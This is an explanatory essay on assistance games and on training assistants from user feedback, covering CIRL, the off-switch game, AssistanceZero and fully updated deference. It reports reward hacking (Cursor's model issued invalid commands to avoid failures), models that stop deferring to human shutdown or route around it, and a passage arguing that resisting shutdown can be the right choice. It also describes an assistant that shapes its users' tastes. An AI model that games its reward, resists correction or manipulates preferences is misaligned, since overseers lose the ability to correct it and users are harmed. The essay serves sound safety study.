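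Users' reactions may be a better training signal when the product lets people check the answer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its coding model on how programmers respond to its work. Cursor can release a new version of the model every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.3 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1 per cent. These are the company's own figures, reported without margins of error.

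Cursor's model learned to exploit its reward too. The company at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's reward therefore led to too many questions, whereas training on hearts at Meta had halved the number of follow-up questions. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem because they were tracking how often the model edited code, and they changed the reward function before the model stopped making edits.

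## An assistant that is unsure what its user wants

Meta and Cursor trained their models to get favourable reactions. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, instead proposed an assistant that treats a reaction as evidence of what the user wants and is not rewarded for the reaction itself. Similarly, a doctor uses a thermometer to check for fever and has no reason to cool the thermometer, since that would lower the reading without treating the fever.

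*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described this as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ, called a prior, and updates these probabilities as it observes the human. Its goal is always to get the human what she wants, and only its estimate of θ changes. For example, a robot that watches someone have coffee every morning should learn to make her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

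Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she makes two paperclips, the robot can infer only that θ is above 0.5. If all values were equally likely beforehand, its average estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to act differently when they know a system is learning from them.

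### Choices, corrections, words and silence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one formula for learning from many kinds of behaviour. For each thing a person does, the designer specifies what else she could have done and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The formula then assumes that people are more likely to choose better options:

P(c | θ) = e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′)).

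Here c is the option she chose, r(c) is how much the matching robot behaviour is worth to her if θ is true, and the sum covers all her options. β measures how reliably she picks the best option. The table applies this to a robot crossing a room with a rug.

| What the person does | What she could have done | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | Picked the other | The two routes |
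| Pushes the robot off the rug | Pushed it somewhere else | The routes that would follow from each push |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Given another instruction | Routes that fit each instruction |
| Switches the robot off | Done nothing | Stopping here and carrying on |
| Does nothing | Switched the robot off | Carrying on and stopping here |
| Writes an objective for the robot | Written a different one | How the robot behaves in training under each |

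In the last row, the robot treats even the designer's formula as evidence. An objective that worked well in training suggests what the designer had in mind there, but the robot remains unsure about situations that training didn't cover.

Suppose the robot is about to cross the rug and puts the chance that its owner minds at 50 per cent. Crossing is worth −2 to her if she minds and 2 if she doesn't, while stopping is worth 0. With β at 1, she would switch the robot off 88 per cent of the time if she minds and 12 per cent of the time if she doesn't. The probability that she minds therefore rises to 88 per cent if she presses the switch and falls to 12 per cent if she watches and does nothing. But if she is out of the house, her silence is no evidence of whether she minds, because she couldn't have pressed the switch.

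The robot combines independent signals by multiplying its odds by a factor for each one. Suppose the owner is half paying attention on the first trip, so β is 0.5, and she lets the robot cross. The odds that she minds fall from 1 to 0.37. On the second trip she is watching closely and switches the robot off, which multiplies the odds by 7.4. The odds are now 2.7, which means a 73 per cent probability that she minds.

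Taking logarithms turns this calculation into a sum, −1 + 2 = 1, in which more reliable signals get more weight. The robot still adds up weighted signals, but it gains nothing by making the total larger or smaller. If it covered the off switch to guarantee silence, the silence would carry no information. Similarly, a chatbot of this kind would gain nothing from the needless goodbyes that Meta's model learned, provided its model of users accounted for their habit of leaving hearts at the end of a chat.

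That proviso is hard to meet. If a good mood makes someone leave both a heart and a thumbs-up, a system that treats them as independent will be too confident. The same problem arises with judges that share errors. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward a robot for how well it does compared with what they expected, so praise may also partly reflect low expectations.

The same formula can help a robot decide what kind of feedback to request. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, the robot learned most from demonstrations at the start, while comparisons became more useful once it only needed to refine its estimate. The robot may also learn from the kind of feedback a person chooses to give. Someone who switches the robot off when she could have nudged it probably thinks a nudge would not be enough.

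### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot is considering a single action and can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the assistant's action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the user always judges correctly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

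The paper proves that deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot doesn't need a separate rule of obedience, but the human's decision must depend on what she wants. If lightning hit the switch 40 per cent of the time regardless of whether the action was good, waiting would be worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

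If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 20 = 6 − 14e.

This is better than switching off as long as e is below about 0.43. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a reliable human | Deferring to one who errs 30% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops being best |
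|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 1.8 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4.4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 5.7 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 99 per cent confident that its action is good should ignore a human who errs 30 per cent of the time. Almost all the loss from deferring comes from the human blocking a good action, so it hardly helps if she is better at spotting bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but they still find that a confident robot may stop deferring.

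Sometimes the robot should act without deferring. Their example is that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot's confidence may be unjustified. If it is 99 per cent confident that an action is good and the real chance is only 60 per cent, it will act at once for an average payoff of −2, when deferring would have been worth 1.8. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that researchers have disagreed about whether this kind of behaviour is desirable or a flaw.

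Making the robot less sure what its user wants strengthens its reason to defer but also makes it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it has many options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot an accurate picture of its own uncertainty, rather than making it as unsure as possible.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Early assistance games typically had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in a version of Minecraft, a video game where players build things out of blocks. A person builds a house from one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, and the assistant can't see which one. The assistant can also place and break blocks, and the two share a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one.

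The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. They then tried rewarding it only for its own correct blocks, which helped slightly. But they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from placing blocks and placing them itself.

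The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts what block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to plan. In tests with a simulated builder, the assistant built about 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for the best PPO assistant, and the builder's own block changes fell from 200 to 158.

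To simulate people, the researchers recorded five volunteers building houses over 18 sessions. They tried eight models of human behaviour, and the most useful combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. With one of these models, AssistanceZero cut the builder's changes from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, much as chatbots are early in their training, cut them only to 241.

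Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with a human expert, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer changes with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Its response to corrections impressed them. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it could work out the right height and remove the others.

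This is good evidence that the approach can work with a very large number of possible goals. But the study was small, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained by the full method that companies use for chatbots, which is hard to apply to Minecraft. The task also avoided much of the usual difficulty, because the software could check every block against the real plan during training and the plan never changed. Few users can supply a complete plan of what they want, even after the work is done.

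Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing something similar for chatbots. One language model would play a user with a task the chatbot can't see, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed it. A chatbot that tricked the simulated user would still get a low score. This should remove one reason to deceive users, but the judge's score would again be a proxy, with the weaknesses of other language model judges.

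### Deciding when to ask

Training on users' reactions led Cursor's model to ask too many questions and Meta's to ask too few. In an assistance game, the value of a question is how much the answer is expected to improve the result. In the off-switch example, a reliable answer is worth 6 when the action has a 60 per cent chance of being good, because without it the best choice is to do nothing. At 99 per cent, it is worth only 0.2, because it raises the expected result from 9.7 to 9.9. If each interruption reduces the user's benefit by 0.5, the assistant should ask in the first case and act without asking in the second.

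*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to language model agents and describes possible user intentions in ordinary words. The assistant's model of the user is deliberately different from the simulated user in the tests, because no real assistant will have a perfect model of its user.

Ordinary chatbots already sometimes ask questions when they are unsure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes tests in which the user's instructions could be unclear about which piece to place. All three models studied were more likely to ask when their own estimates were more spread out. GPT-5 asked by far the most, while the older GPT-4.1 almost always placed a piece without asking. Nearly all the questions named the piece causing the confusion. But a model that asks good questions may still not accept correction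 later.

### When the assistant's model is wrong

An assistant can learn only what its prior and its model of the user allow. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make a system ignore an order to shut down.

In Carey's example, the human can't be sure that the programmers got the reward formula right. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. A safe action is worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a sign error and the system calculates 2 + 52θ instead. A faulty system therefore calculates 2 or 54 for the risky action, both higher than 1, and takes it whatever the human says. In 5 per cent of all cases, the system is faulty and θ is 1, so she loses 50. Even if everything else goes perfectly, her average result is −1.05.

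Suppose she can order a shutdown, worth 0, before the harm happens. The faulty system still calculates that carrying on is worth at least 2, so it ignores her. Its uncertainty about θ doesn't cover the mistake, so it calculates that carrying on is better than shutting down whatever the value of θ.

If the engineers instead program the system to obey any shutdown order, she can first ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. This is worth 1 with a working system and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty system that finds a route around the point where she can stop it will take that route. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, because even a working system would then shut down instead of doing its job. A reward exactly equal to what the system expects to lose by shutting down works if the detour slightly reduces its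 reward, but fails if the detour slightly increases it.

A coding error can ruin almost any design, and a system that considers several possible objectives can recover from some mistakes that a system with a fixed objective can't. But an off switch is most needed for mistakes that nobody anticipated. Carey therefore wants safety to depend on something like one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on a correct prior over everything people might want.

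The assistant's model of the human can also be wrong. In Minecraft, the assistants that helped least were trained with builders who pursued the plan almost perfectly. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a system of this kind will shut down when it should. These conditions include that the person never orders an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows everything the person has observed. A chatbot will often fail the second condition because it sees little of a user's life outside the chat.

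### When there is nothing left to learn

Another objection applies even if the assistant reasons flawlessly. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that if an assistant defers to people because they know something it doesn't, it will stop deferring once it learns that information. The article appeared on Arbital, a website that explained AI alignment and other technical subjects.

Suppose an assistant has narrowed down what people want to two equally likely possibilities, and no action serves both well. The best compromise is worth 3. If people switch the assistant off and do the work themselves, the result is worth 6, because they know what they want. If the assistant knew too, it could produce a result worth 10. It should prefer being switched off to acting on the compromise. But it may also be able to avoid the switch, watch people until it learns what they want, and then produce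 the result worth 10. So a capable assistant that expects to learn this later has a reason to resist being switched off now.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a limitation of this kind in 2016. In their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from whether she presses the switch. They noted that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

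Designers can't avoid this by making the assistant expect to learn nothing more from people, since its only reason to defer to them is that it treats their behaviour as evidence of what they want.

One reply is that resisting can be the right choice. If one of the two possibilities is correct, people get 10 instead of 6. People may strongly dislike losing control of a machine, but a correct account of their wishes would include this, and the benefit of resisting would shrink or disappear. On this view, an assistant that has learned what people want does no harm by acting on it. The danger is that both possibilities are wrong, which is again the problem of a wrong prior.

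Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is and would presumably welcome evidence. But if every possibility it considers involves paperclips, no evidence will teach it that people don't want paperclips.

Arbital argues that any prior anyone currently knows how to write would probably lead to a wrong answer of this sort, and that an advanced AI would also resist attempts to replace its prior. It accepts that a rule for learning human values may be much simpler than a full description of them. That is some reason to hope that learning won't require the enormous amounts of information that Marklund and colleagues calculated for fixed objectives. But according to Arbital, no formal proposal for such a rule had survived criticism as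 of 2017.

The argument is less pressing for today's assistants, which are far from having learned everything about their users. An assistant that knows it is still unsure will often do better to ask. This could be useful for a long time, even if it offers no protection in the end. Users' wishes also change, so an assistant may never finish learning about them.

### Preferences that the assistant changes

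In the 2016 definition of an assistance game, θ never changes. An assistant that relied on this would misunderstand a user whose tastes had changed, because it would assume they had always been the same. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version in which the user's private knowledge of her wishes can change from one round to the next. Whether an assistant responds to such changes is a separate question from whether it causes them.

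*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes cases where the system's own actions can change the user's preferences, θ. The user might then judge the same event good by today's standards but bad by next year's, so the designer has to decide which standards count. The paper shows that existing alignment methods may reward a system for influencing people in questionable ways.

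Suppose a news assistant can send a reader either thoughtful or angry articles for a year. She now values a month of thoughtful articles at 5 and a month of angry ones at 1. After a month of angry articles, she would value the angry ones at 9 a month and the thoughtful ones at 3.

| Standard used to judge the year | Thoughtful articles | Angry articles |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the start | 60 | 12 |
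| Her tastes after a month of angry articles | 36 | 108 |
| Whatever her tastes are at the time | 60 | 100 |

An assistant that maximises what its user values at the time will send her angry articles and change her tastes until she really does prefer them. It doesn't need to deceive her or misread her reactions. Unlike the chatbots that learned to target susceptible users, which exploited an existing weakness, this assistant creates the preference it then satisfies.

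Judging everything by her original tastes would prevent this, but it would also prevent changes she might welcome. With opera in place of the angry articles, the same numbers could describe someone who is bored at first and comes to love it, so an assistant can't tell manipulation from education by the totals alone. It would need another standard, such as whether she would have agreed to the change if she had understood it in advance, though people don't always know what they would have agreed to.

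### Roles instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. It disputes the claims that preferences adequately represent human values and that rational people must maximise expected utility. It also points out that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. In an assistance game, a user's wish for help reading a former partner's private messages counts like any other preference. The assistant's uncertainty gives it a reason to check whether she means it, but no reason to refuse once she confirms.

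The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate these standards. For example, a good accountant doesn't help clients commit fraud, even if they sincerely want to. Role standards would also discourage flattery, because many people enjoy unearned praise but would probably agree that a business adviser shouldn't give it.

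Several people can also want incompatible things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to a robot that maximises the sum of several people's rewards. As in voting, people may then misrepresent their preferences to get their way. The paper examines a version in which people first have to live with the options they claim to prefer, so lying leaves them with options they like less. Negotiated standards would face the same problem, since a company or a pressure group can exaggerate its concerns.

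An assistant could treat feedback as evidence of what each user wants, within limits set by fixed standards. Jeon and colleagues, who want robots to keep learning from their users, also think designers of driverless cars may need to set limits that no user's feedback can change. But somebody has to make the assistant follow these standards and check that it does, which OpenAI failed to do with its own rule against sycophancy.
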